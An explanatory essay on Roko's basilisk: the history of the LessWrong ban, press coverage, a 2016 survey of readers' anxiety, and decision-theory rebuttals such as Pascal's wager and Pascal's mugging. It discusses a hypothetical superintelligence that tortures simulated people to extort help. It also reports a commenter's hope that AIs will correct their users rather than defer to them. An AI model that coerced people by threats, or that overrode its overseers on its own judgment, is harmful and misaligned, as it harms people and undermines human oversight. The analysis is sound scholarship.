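The analogy fails here because experts can read a dangerous program without running it, but no one can examine a dangerous argument without understanding it. This is a reason to have a few volunteers examine the argument first, but it does not justify deleting objections to an argument that people can already find elsewhere, as they soon could with Roko's.

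### How the ban spread the story

LessWrong's article acknowledges that the ban had the opposite of its intended effect, which is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. RationalWiki notes that LessWrong users had posted plenty of silly extrapolations of the site's ideas before, and that other users had downvoted and ignored almost all of them. Roko's post was already unpopular when it was deleted, so it might well have been ignored too.

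One commenter in 2015 was less sure that censorship usually fails, because people only hear about the failures. On Reddit, moderators can delete a comment without telling its writer, who still sees it. He cited a bot that removed every post about the carmaker Tesla from a large technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed. This is a fair objection to treating the Streisand effect as a law. It also suggests that the public anger did more than the deletion to make Roko's post famous.

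The ban silenced people who thought the argument was nonsense as well as people who believed it. Many of the comments that Yudkowsky deleted with the post were refutations, as were many that moderators deleted later. An outsider in 2012 could see that LessWrong's founder had forbidden the subject and could find almost nobody on the site explaining what was wrong with the argument, so it was natural to conclude that the users were afraid of it. Bensinger blamed the moderation policy for much of the mythology, because users had so little opportunity to say what they thought.

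RationalWiki's editors had mentioned the basilisk in their article on LessWrong when hardly anyone else was writing about it, and readers worried by the idea started emailing them for help. The editors responded with a separate article, which included a long list of reasons not to worry. For several years, therefore, the fullest published refutation of the basilisk was on a site hostile to LessWrong. The article also spread the story. In June 2014 a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), quoted RationalWiki's sentences about distressed readers, then warned its readers that they might now be in danger too.

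A month later, David Auerbach's *Slate* article, *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*, took the story to a much larger audience. The question in its subtitle was why "techno-futurists" were so "freaked out". According to Auerbach, Yudkowsky had said that Roko gave several LessWrong users nightmares, although Roko had mentioned only one person, at the Institute, in the post. Auerbach also suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger took this to mean that many LessWrong users accepted the argument because they were autistic, and objected that Auerbach had never established how many users accepted it.

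In November 2014 the web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a caption to a strip about Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. Commenters on LessWrong's *Today's xkcd* realized that curious readers would search for the phrase and find RationalWiki at the top of the results. One suggested that LessWrong should have a page about what its users actually thought. Yudkowsky wrote a twelve-paragraph comment about RationalWiki, and another writer told him that this was not the best way to limit the damage. He also joked that future superintelligences must be punishing simulated copies of everyone who mentioned the basilisk by making them sit through endless forum threads about it.

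### Bensinger's corrections

LessWrong published its page in October 2015, and Bensinger announced it with a list of corrections. He wrote that commenters had quickly rejected Roko's basic points and that little had come of those points since.

Bensinger also corrected the claim that people had used the argument to raise money. RationalWiki's introduction at the time called the basilisk "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about the Singularity or donate to the cause. Bensinger could find no example of this use, and Roko himself had wanted to stop anyone from building the AI he described. Bensinger thought other sites had copied the claim from RationalWiki until it looked well supported. A Business Insider writer, for instance, told readers that they had better help the robots or the robots would kill them.

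Bensinger blamed the mistake on a confusion about logic. Someone who says "if we build this AI, it will torture people who did not help" may be urging you to help or urging you not to build it. He thought the difference mattered because trying to extort money with bad philosophy is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where someone once posted it. RationalWiki later removed the phrase "an argument used" from its introduction but kept the mistake.

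His last complaint was about the informal, mocking tone of articles in *Slate* and RationalWiki. He worried that it would lead readers to conclude that only hobbyists cared about problems like Newcomb's, when professional philosophers still disagree about them.

Some of his readers remained unconvinced. One agreed that essentially nobody had accepted Roko's argument exactly as presented, but wrote that many LessWrong users, including Yudkowsky, had found something similar plausible. Bensinger answered that users did hold several unusual views, such as those on AI catastrophe and Newcomb's problem, and that critics often used the basilisk as a stand-in for them. This seems right, and critics would do better to attack those views directly, since a person can think that a superintelligence will probably kill everyone without thinking that it will punish anybody for failing to donate.

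### From a forum to a song

The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood" in 2015. She said an artificial intelligence would torture the character forever, but the character was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk made the same pun and contacted Grimes, who said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. They began a relationship, and reporters covering it explained the decision theory argument behind the pun to readers of celebrity news.

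Some of the explanations introduced new errors. The Conversation compared the basilisk to Newcomb's problem and said that the paradox lies in whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. But the problem arises even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Later that year Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of anyone who listened. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because he believes digital overlords will punish anyone who didn't help them. Both jokes use the popular version of the argument, in which the sensible response is to obey. The basilisk also inspired a play in Washington, a comic book and a murder mystery set at a conference on the Singularity.

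More recently, writers have used the basilisk to explain the behaviour of powerful people in technology. In *Why Peter Thiel embraced Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blogger at World of Weird Things wonders what doomsday Thiel has in mind and why he seems to be working on both sides of it, and writes that the basilisk is "the only thing that comes to mind". The title presents this guess as fact. Thiel did give the Institute money in its early years, but a donation is not evidence that he believed Roko's argument.

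In 2026, more than ten years after Bensinger's corrections, West Coast Stat Views quoted a writer who repeated *Slate*'s sentence about several users having nightmares. The writer admits that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists expect a superintelligence to have. This criticism is more careful than claiming that all rationalists believe in the basilisk, but Roko's post is an odd choice of evidence because rationalists have written about superintelligence at length elsewhere.

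### A religious reading

Auerbach wrote that for its believers, the Singularity "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". RationalWiki recommends mentally replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Roko's AI closely resembles God in some ways. It is benevolent and immensely powerful, and it condemns some people to a kind of hell. It also spares those who never heard of it, much as many Christian and Islamic theologians have thought that God will save people who never had a chance to hear the truth.

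In *Don't read this post*, the social anthropologist Beth Singler (2016) announced a study of these parallels that she later published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. The journal's title refers to commitments that take a religious form even though the people who hold them may not consider them religious. Singler was interested in how a community that calls itself secular draws a moral boundary between itself and religion, not in whether Roko's argument was valid.

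*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* cites Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, the pages on LessWrong and RationalWiki, Auerbach's article, and threads in which Reddit users tried to defeat the basilisk. It also draws on earlier scholarship about religious ideas in AI, such as Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI*.

Singler argues that expecting the Singularity to be a being with its own purposes is a form of implicit religion. She finds this significant because the communities she studied deride religion and present themselves as perfecting human reason in opposition to it, yet return to religious stories. In *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, published by The Last Word on Nothing, the journalist Sally Adee quoted Singler, who found it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" was adopting "religious categories, narratives and tropes". Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry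 Artificial Intelligence* then quoted the same remark alongside Auerbach's line about God.

Some of the religious flavour comes from the retellings, however. Singler describes Roko's AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable" and says that people often call it "the Singularity". An inevitable being with that name sounds much more like a god than the machine in the original post. Roko wrote that *if* a positive singularity occurred, the resulting AI *might* have committed itself to punishing people, so he treated the Singularity as an event and the AI as a possible result of it. The phrase "hypothetical, but inevitable" also appears in RationalWiki's article. Adee uses nearly the same words, misdates the post to 2011 and mentions offshoots in which the AI travels through time.

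The parallel is also weaker because people could change which AI gets built, while believers do not usually think they could prevent God from existing or arrange for a different one. Roko wanted the Institute to change its AI design for this reason, and Yudkowsky later said that he would build a different AI.

LessWrong users replied more simply that hardly anyone believed the argument. Gwern, a prominent user, wrote that only a few people on the site seemed to take it very seriously, and found it funny how confidently outsiders described the believers when they didn't know any. But in 2013 Michael Anissimov, formerly the Institute's advocacy director, wrote that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

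If Gwern was right, the basilisk is poor evidence of what LessWrong users were committed to, but this weakens Singler's study less than Auerbach's article. Singler was partly interested in how users responded to an idea that looked religious, and users who dismissed it were also distinguishing themselves from religion. Auerbach's comparison with God doesn't depend on anyone believing Roko either, because many users did hope for a benevolent AI that would run the world. But that hope is a separate belief, and most of Roko's commenters seem to have kept it while rejecting his conclusion.

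Scholars of religion have continued to use the example. In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, Isbrücker (2024) considers it alongside other secular, religious and spiritual speculation about AI, and suggests that attention to the most extreme utopias and catastrophes may obscure larger facts about the technology.

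## Who was frightened, and how much is known

Gwern thought that only a few LessWrong users took the basilisk very seriously, while *Slate* described the site's users as "freaked out". In the early years, the evidence for either view was mostly a handful of comments. Roko himself is the best-documented case of someone being frightened.

### Roko's own account

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reprints a comment Roko made on a thread about research careers when he returned to LessWrong in December 2010. He wished he had never followed the link that first made him think about transhumanism and, through it, the Singularity. He wrote that his mind had come across tools that it could use to do itself a large amount of potential harm in a moment of carelessness or stupidity. He accepted that this harm had to be multiplied by a small probability, but "not a very small one", and mentioned "1/500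 type numbers".

Roko did not explain what the 1/500 measured. The most natural reading is that it was his chance of suffering the harm he had in mind. A commenter under his original post thought one in a billion was too high a probability for the AI even existing, and Roko's figure is two million times larger. If his argument has six premises, each with about a 35 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about one in 500. At 10 per cent each, it would be one in a million. Roko therefore either thought no step in the argument was very weak or was worried about more than this version of it.

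The comment is good evidence that he still considered the danger real after five months, but weaker evidence of how frightened he was day to day, because he was also trying to deter other people. IFLScience's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, quotes more of what he wrote. He told readers that three smart people now thought it was a bad idea to spread this, although two had initially disagreed, and that anyone who still wanted to know more deserved what they got.

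He seems to have changed his mind later. According to RationalWiki, in 2020 he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that it has the same flaw. Just as there are many possible gods, there are many possible AIs, and they might punish you for opposite things.

### One person's nightmares

The most repeated story of distress is Roko's claim that an unnamed person at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares. IFLScience attributes the report to Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder. If Yudkowsky had written it, he would have been confirming Roko's claim.

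But Yudkowsky was quoting Roko's post before replying to it. When a LessWrong commenter made the same mistake in 2015, Bensinger corrected it, noting that the passage refers to the frightened person as "ve", a gender-neutral pronoun. Roko had used a form of the same pronoun the day before the basilisk post, writing about someone under pressure from "ver partner". The passage also answers readers who doubt that the threat could motivate anyone, an objection that Roko needed to address and Yudkowsky didn't. Yudkowsky's own words start just after the passage, where he says he doesn't usually talk like this.

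Roko is therefore the only source for the nightmares. He was an intern at the Institute and could easily have known about them, but he was also using them as evidence for his argument.

In the sentence that West Coast Stat Views quotes, *Slate* turned this one person into several LessWrong users and reported that Roko had brought them "to the point of breakdown". Roko's post mentions no breakdown, and the person was having nightmares before he published anything, so the post could not have caused them. *Slate* may have combined this person's story with Yudkowsky's notice, which said that the post had harmed more than one reader.

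### Readers who asked for help

In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky did not say how many readers had been harmed, what had happened to them or how he knew. According to RationalWiki, some commenters complained that reading Roko's words had made the AI more likely to punish them. They had clearly understood the argument and may have been frightened by it, or they may just have thought that Roko had behaved badly.

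The emails to RationalWiki's editors are better evidence. Nobody outside the site can check them, and the editors, who dislike LessWrong, did not publish a count. But they added a section of advice for worried readers and offered further help on the article's discussion page, which suggests that people had written to them. The editors also link to LessWrong users who were trying to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that a future AI could not make copies of them to torture.

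One LessWrong commenter asked whether the idea had really affected a significant number of people or whether this was "an urban legend". The commenter argued that any unusual idea upsets somebody, so a ban meant to protect readers is justified only if the idea upsets more people than usual. This standard is reasonable, but nobody could apply it in 2010 because nobody had counted how many people were affected.

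### The 2016 survey

Six years later, LessWrong users tried to count how many people the basilisk had frightened. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* covers 3,083 respondents from the site's "diaspora" (its current and former users and the readers of related blogs), surveyed from 24 March to 1 May 2016. The user who ran the survey, ingres, gave the basilisk a whole section because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation.

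Of the 2,077 people who answered the first of these questions, 1,521 said they knew what the basilisk was. The answers to three later questions were as follows.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?" | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): its conclusions don't apply, for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
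| "Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk?" | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

About one person in five had therefore felt some anxiety, but someone who had been uneasy for a second could truthfully answer yes. Another question covered the longest time they had spent worrying. ingres concluded that 93.8 per cent of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure mistakenly includes 714 people who said they had never worried. Of the 804 who had worried, 711 (88 per cent) did so for an hour or less and 93 for a day or more. Twenty-five worried for at least a week, and four of these chose "years".

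These answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 804 people said they had spent time worrying but only 331 said they had felt any anxiety. Some of the 804 probably counted time spent thinking about the argument as worry. If the 331 include everyone who worried for a day or more, then over a quarter of them worried for that long.

The 75 people who thought the argument was correct surprised ingres, who had expected no more than a couple of per cent. Some may not have been serious. A few per cent of people will agree with almost anything in a survey, which Scott Alexander calls the "lizardman constant", and ingres regretted not measuring it by asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. But only one of the 75 claimed to have read a story that ingres had invented to catch dishonest answers. This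 is a weak test, because only seven people in the whole survey claimed to have read it.

Only about half of the 75 thought ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for reasons of decision theory. So about 36 people, or 2.5 per cent of those who answered, both accepted Roko's argument and thought such ideas were dangerous in roughly the way he did.

The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages cannot be applied to LessWrong users in general. People who had been badly frightened may have left the community or avoided a survey with a long section on the subject. Few seem to have skipped just that section, since only eight people left its first question blank and then answered the question about depression that came after it. The respondents also differed from Roko's original readers, as only 13 per cent regularly read LessWrong, while 64 per cent regularly read Scott Alexander's blog.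 Of the 323 people who said they had come across the argument in Roko's post, many had probably read a copy, because the post was on the site for less than four hours.

The survey mostly supports Gwern. Very few people accepted the argument without qualification, and fewer still worried about it for long. But 25 people worried for a week or more, which is too many to dismiss the fear as a legend, especially if the worst affected did not take the survey.

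The survey also gives some idea of how the fear affected donations to the Institute, which had become MIRI by then. People who accepted the argument and people who had worried about it were each about twice as likely as others to have donated. ingres suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to take the argument seriously. Those who accepted the argument made up 5 per cent of respondents and had given $6,601, about 5 per cent of all the donations. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10. Roko's AI would punish anyone who gave less than everything they could, so it is unlikely that many of them were trying to buy their safety.

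### Fearing an argument you reject

At least 256 of the anxious people did not accept the argument outright, even if all 75 who did were anxious. Some of the 256 gave the qualified yes, but others must have feared something they thought was wrong or had not been persuaded of.

People can reject an argument and still fear it, because rejecting an argument usually means thinking it is probably wrong. Someone who is 99.8 per cent sure they are safe is left with Roko's one chance in 500. If they have also learned to multiply small probabilities by enormous outcomes, they may feel that it would be irrational to stop worrying. RationalWiki adds that people are bad at ignoring tiny probabilities and tend to treat anything they can't rule out as worth monitoring. Detail makes this worse, because each new detail makes a story more vivid and easier to believe, even though it also gives the story another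 way to be false.

RationalWiki also mentions scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having sinned or done something morally wrong, which is often a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A person with OCD typically has an unwanted thought, does something to make sure all is well, feels better for a while and then has the thought again. They often know the fear is unreasonable, so being told this doesn't help much. Roko's argument is well suited to provoking this kind of fear. Under it, a person must give 100 per cent of their disposable income, and almost nobody can be certain they have given that much. Knowing about the duty is also part of the offence, and a person can't undo that knowledge by deciding to think about something else.

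The survey partly supports this explanation. ingres tested Auerbach's suggestion about autism and found that autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have been anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders or OCD. Respondents with schizophrenia were less likely to have been anxious, though there may have been too few of them to tell. These results don't show that people who feared the basilisk had a disorder. Anxious people worry about many things, and 189 respondents said they had worried about the basilisk only for that reason.

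A LessWrong user whose comments appear in *Question about deletion* became afraid of the basilisk after first dismissing it for the reasons a causal decision theorist would give. They had remained uneasy, and the argument began to make sense to them when they learned about functional decision theory. They wished they had never heard of the basilisk.

This user had asked for objections and did not think anyone had given a good one. They said they would settle for a very powerful counterargument and did not need a proof. But in an earlier exchange, another user had understood them to want a proof, on the grounds that some torture would always be painful enough to outweigh everything else. No ordinary objection can reassure someone who reasons this way. If an objection makes the threat seem a thousand times less likely, they can imagine a torture a thousand times worse, and the expected harm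 stays the same.

The user also wrote that, because of the basilisk, they would not work on making AI safe even if they could. This is only one person's reaction, but it is the opposite of what the threat from Roko's AI was meant to achieve.

### When thinking is the danger

Roko and Yudkowsky had both told readers that the danger lay in examining the argument. People normally examine an argument that frightens them to see whether it works, but readers who believed this warning would have thought it unsafe to look for a mistake. The ban also made it hard to learn whether anyone else had found one.

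The user in *Question about deletion* gave two reasons for not working through how the argument would apply to particular possible futures. They said that no single future would settle the matter, because the answer depends on how common each kind of future is, and that they did not want to become more entangled. They guessed that a being much more intelligent than a human could stop itself from thinking about many such threats before it was caught up in them.

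Yudkowsky's warning applies only to someone who can model a superintelligence well enough for it to blackmail them, and he later said that nobody knew enough to do this. Worried people therefore come no closer to the danger by thinking longer about the argument, though they may well lose sleep. If he had said this in 2010 and left the refutations up, frightened readers would have had an easier time.

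### Fearing that it has already begun

A person who thinks they may already be in the AI's simulation can't take comfort from the fact that nobody has built the AI yet. The same LessWrong user did not claim to know whether a basilisk was simulating anyone, but thought people could not rule it out or treat the chance as negligible.

Clear accounts of this fear are much rarer than arguments about it. One commenter in 2015 believed that someone playing the human in an AI-box experiment had released the AI after hearing a threat like the one in Armstrong's story. This was hearsay, and even a player who gave in during the game may not have been afraid of being a simulation. Most people who replied to Armstrong in 2010 seem to have enjoyed the problem.

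RationalWiki advises people with this fear to act as though the AI is already simulating them and ignore the threat anyway. An accurate simulation would show the AI that threats don't work on them, and an inaccurate one would simulate someone else. The second point depends on what counts as a copy, since a poor copy can still be a conscious person who suffers. But the advice is the same whether or not they are in a simulation, so they can stop worrying without settling that question.

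### What people say helps

RationalWiki also goes through the conditions that the basilisk needs and reminds readers that all of them together are less likely than any one alone. It adds that humans are not bound by decision theories and can stop using one that gives terrible results. This could reassure someone who became frightened by learning more decision theory, as the user in *Question about deletion* did.

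The article then recommends spending time with reasonable people who have nothing to do with LessWrong, and talking about something else. If this is not enough, it suggests seeing a therapist, particularly at a university, where therapists have probably met students with scrupulosity or depression brought on by philosophy. Its authors don't know of a therapy that works especially well for that kind of depression, but they think any therapist will know how to help with anxiety that the patient already considers unreasonable.

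The editors are not clinicians, and their only evidence that any of this works is that other people have worked through the fear and calmed down. The arguments will probably help most with readers who have never seen a refutation. Someone who has read them all and still wants another may be using them for reassurance, and would probably do better talking to friends or a therapist. The survey results are also mildly encouraging, since 331 people had felt anxious about the basilisk at some point but only 89 said they were worrying about it when they responded.

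### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

In 2025 The New York Times reported that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. LaSota is the central figure in a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, and prosecutors have charged several people associated with the group in connection with killings. The newspaper quoted a passage from her blog in which she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

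This first-hand statement is more extreme than anything Roko wrote about himself, but it describes a different threat. Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to prevent a catastrophe, while the AIs in LaSota's account punish her for trying to prevent one. A person who believed in both threats would expect to be punished whatever they did. The passage also describes how she came to hold her belief, but it is not evidence that others in the group shared it.

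It also doesn't show that the belief led anyone to violence. By itself, a fear of being tortured for trying to save the world is a reason to stop trying. Connecting that fear to a killing would require evidence about the accused, such as a message or testimony in which they gave the threat as their reason. Hundreds of people in the 2016 survey had also been anxious about the basilisk, so that anxiety can't explain much about why a few people were accused of murder.

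Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization that teaches reasoning skills, gave The New York Times a broader explanation. She described an "all-or-nothing thing" in how people think about AI, which they expect either to solve every problem or to literally kill everybody, and said that this was already part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Her explanation depends on how high people think the stakes are and doesn't require anyone to have believed in the basilisk. Many people who had never worried about Roko's argument thought the stakes were just as high.

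## Whether such concerns should guide action

A person can think the basilisk is very unlikely and still wonder whether to act on it. When people compare choices by expected value, a small probability matters if the outcome is bad enough, and a superintelligence might be able to make someone suffer for a very long time. Blaise Pascal reasoned the same way about God in the seventeenth century, and most of the objections to his argument also apply to the basilisk.

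### Pascal's wager

In a note in his *Pensées*, Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everybody has to bet one way or the other, and that God is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs his main argument from three premises: if God exists, those who wager for God gain an infinite reward, while every other outcome has some finite value; you should give God's existence a probability above zero; and you should choose the act with the highest expected value. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so on these premises you should wager for God even if you think the chance that God exists is one in a trillion.

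Infinite rewards also make it hard to compare actions by expected value. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected reward is half of infinity, which is still infinity. Even ignoring the argument and eating a hamburger has the same expected value as wagering for God now, as long as there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway.

The better-known objection is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later pointed out that salvation might be found only among the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

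The equivalent for the basilisk is an AI that punishes exactly those who helped. An AI could have sensible reasons to do this. Suppose two groups are each trying to build a superintelligence and the second succeeds. By Roko's reasoning, its AI had an incentive to stop people from funding the first group. A benevolent AI might also want to discourage people from giving in to blackmail. By 2020, Roko had come to think that his argument had this flaw.

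### When opposite possibilities cancel

The two AIs cancel out only if they are equally likely. Craig Duncan explains why in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, using the example of two lottery tickets. An urn contains a million marbles, one of them white. The first ticket wins unless someone draws the white marble, and the second wins only if someone draws it. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd not to care which one you got. Duncan suggests replacing infinity with a finite number as large as you like, so that probabilities matter again.

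His formula is easy to adapt to the basilisk. Let p be the probability that an AI will punish you unless you help, and q the probability that an AI will punish you if you do. Let L be how bad the punishment is and c the cost of helping. Helping then has an expected value of

(p − q) × L − c

and is worthwhile only if p − q is greater than c/L. In the table, helping costs 1 and the punishment is a trillion times worse.

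| p | q | Expected value of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0 | +999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.9 in a billion | +99 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | −1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.1 in a billion | −101 |

The first row includes only one AI, which is how a frightened person tends to see the problem. Adding a rival AI, as in the other rows, does not remove the problem, because a small difference between two tiny probabilities is enough to determine whether to help. In this example, helping is the better choice if p is more than 0.1 per cent larger than q, and nobody can estimate the probabilities of imaginary AIs that accurately.

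Duncan reaches a similar conclusion about religion. He claims only that a responsible person has no good grounds for thinking a god who favours sceptics is less likely than one who favours Christians, not that the two are equally likely. The same reply works for the basilisk. If you have no idea which of p and q is larger, the difference between them gives you no reason to donate, and donating still costs money. Someone who follows Weatherson in using ranges of probability may get no answer from the formula, but that isn't a reason to donate either.

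Defenders of the wager have tried to show that some gods are more likely than others. They say that invented gods have no tradition behind them, or that a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with peculiar tastes. The LessWrong thread *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* contains a similar reply about AI. One user offered the many-gods objection as an answer to acausal blackmail. Another pointed out that people will not pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds, so the argument has to be about which AIs are likely to exist.

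This is a good correction, since an AI that wants people to help build it is surely more likely than one that wants them to hinder it. But the AI weighed against Roko's in the formula is more likely to be a competitor, or one that dislikes blackmail, and it is much harder to say whether those are less likely than Roko's. The basilisk's fame could make such an AI more or less likely. It might inspire someone to build one, but it has also led people such as Yudkowsky to say that they would build something else.

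### Pascal's mugging

Roko's AI never speaks to the people it threatens. A spoken threat makes the two possibilities less evenly matched, because the words are at least some evidence that the speaker means them. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

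The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is vastly larger, yet it takes only six characters to write. The usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. By adding a few characters, the mugger can therefore increase the number of victims far more than he lowers the probability that he is telling the truth.

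Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI. A person would laugh and walk away, but an AI that strictly followed its calculations might hand over the money or sacrifice the Earth, and nothing in its hardware would stop it from running an unreasonable program. Like Duncan, he noticed that when the numbers are finite, opposite possibilities are unlikely to cancel exactly. He had no satisfactory solution and asked his readers for one.

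Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging*, with smaller numbers and Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he is from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that he will. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

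Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists more successfully. He thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would repay ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much smaller chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much. If Pascal's confidence always fell at least as fast as the offer grew, no offer would be large enough. The mugger wins by getting Pascal to commit to a probability before naming the reward.

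Commenters under Yudkowsky's post argued that confidence should fall like this because a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one, so a number too big to check is almost no evidence of what the speaker can do. One commenter added that if he let very unlikely threats dominate his decisions, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. Hanson suggested another reason, that if a vast number of people are at risk, any particular person you meet is very unlikely to be able to decide what happens to them. Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied this strictly would refuse to believe they could affect so many people even after seeing overwhelming evidence.

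Hanson's idea also offers little help to someone who is afraid only for themselves. Setting a limit on how bad they consider any outcome to be would help them more. If they decide that nothing could be more than a million times worse for them than losing all their savings, it is not worth giving up those savings to avoid a threat with less than one chance in a million of coming true.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) proposes a more direct approach, ignoring very small probabilities altogether, but admits that the cut-off is a bit arbitrary. One reason to ignore them is that expected values are most convincing for gambles that you repeat often enough for the wins to make up for the losses. If Pascal accepted an offer like the mugger's every second for 80 years, he would still have only about one chance in four million of ever being paid.

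Arguments for ignoring tiny probabilities would not have helped Roko in December 2010, because the figure he mentioned was one in 500. People sensibly insure themselves against less likely disasters. Someone who believes such an estimate should re-examine the argument that produced it.

### Ignoring it

The simplest advice is to do nothing, because nobody knows enough to take acausal influence into account in any real decision. You would need to know which distant agents exist, what they want, whether they can predict you and how they would respond. A mistake about any of these could lead you to do the wrong thing. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023), a post about what distant civilizations might agree on, gave the example that, for all we know, most civilizations in the multiverse hate logarithmic spirals for some reason, in which case humans are unknowingly breaking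 an important rule.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) gives advice to frightened readers. Its writer, Raemon, moderates LessWrong, where about once a month a new user arrives who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. People used to explain why the threat fails, and the newcomer would raise an exception they had not covered. Raemon came to think that no explanation would satisfy most of these newcomers, because looking for one was part of what kept them anxious.

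Raemon's main argument, like Yudkowsky's in 2014, is that humans cannot model an AI in enough detail to make a deal with it. One commenter adds that understanding a decision theory, such as timeless decision theory, does not make a reader an agent that runs on it, however well the reader understands it.

Raemon also argues that either acausal trade is risky, in which case you shouldn't think about it, or it isn't, in which case worrying is a waste of time. Some researchers believe that thinking about it is risky but useful, a possibility this argument leaves out. The argument is better advice for someone who is already distressed and has no plans to do research. Raemon compares them to someone who has just been through a break-up and wants to text their ex at two in the morning. Texting may sometimes be a good idea, but probably not until they have stopped wanting to so badly.

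Pascal would reply that you cannot avoid betting, since doing nothing is also a choice. If your decisions are linked to those of distant agents, then ignoring them is a sign that they are ignoring you. But you lose by this only if you could have done something better, and people who advise ignoring them deny that anyone knows what that would be. Another commenter said that many questions would be hugely important if we could do something about them, but are unimportant in practice because we have no way to make progress.

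The advice is harder to defend as a general rule. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century and that people should try to understand *that* danger properly. Both arguments look equally strange at first, and Raemon admits to not knowing how to tell newcomers which one deserves more thought.

Someone who follows this advice will do nothing differently unless they are anxious. For anxious people, Raemon suggests much the same things as RationalWiki's editors, plus sleep and exercise. These suggestions are guesses, since Raemon had never watched anyone go from being very worried to not being worried. But Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and they mostly get on with their lives.

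### Refusing threats and leaving the rest

In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people to ignore acausal blackmail as a matter of policy. In the same comment, he wrote that people should leave any acausal trade worth making to a Friendly AI, but this advice got much less attention. He thought such an AI would probably also act to cancel out the effects of any real blackmail, so that no other superintelligence would have a motive to try it.

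The best argument for waiting is that we seem to lose little by it. A civilization that we will never meet cannot withdraw its offer because we took a century to think about it. Our successors, human or machine, should understand decision theory better than we do, and may have the computing power to work out who else exists. But an early mistake could do serious harm, especially if it is a binding commitment. Refusing threats in the meantime requires no theory of what distant agents want, and many people would refuse them on moral grounds anyway. The philosopher Terence Penelhum objected to Pascal's wager that if God condemns honest non-believers, then anyone who wagers for God becomes complicit in an injustice. Someone who gives money to an AI because it tortures people who don't would face a similar objection.

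But these successors do not exist yet, and the people alive now will shape them. One commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with Yudkowsky that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was quite worried about what happens after someone builds an advanced AI. The argument that humans know too little to be worth threatening will no longer protect us then, because the AI might know enough and might be acting for us. If it has a bad decision theory, it could give in to a threat or commit itself too early, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

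This commenter therefore wanted AIs' philosophical ability to keep pace with their other abilities, so that they could correct their users' mistakes instead of merely deferring to them. For most people, the only immediate effect of this answer is that they have a reason to refuse. People who design or fund AI would work harder to ensure that it can reason about unfamiliar philosophical problems, and would avoid building in a fixed answer to this one.

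### Cooperating with distant strangers

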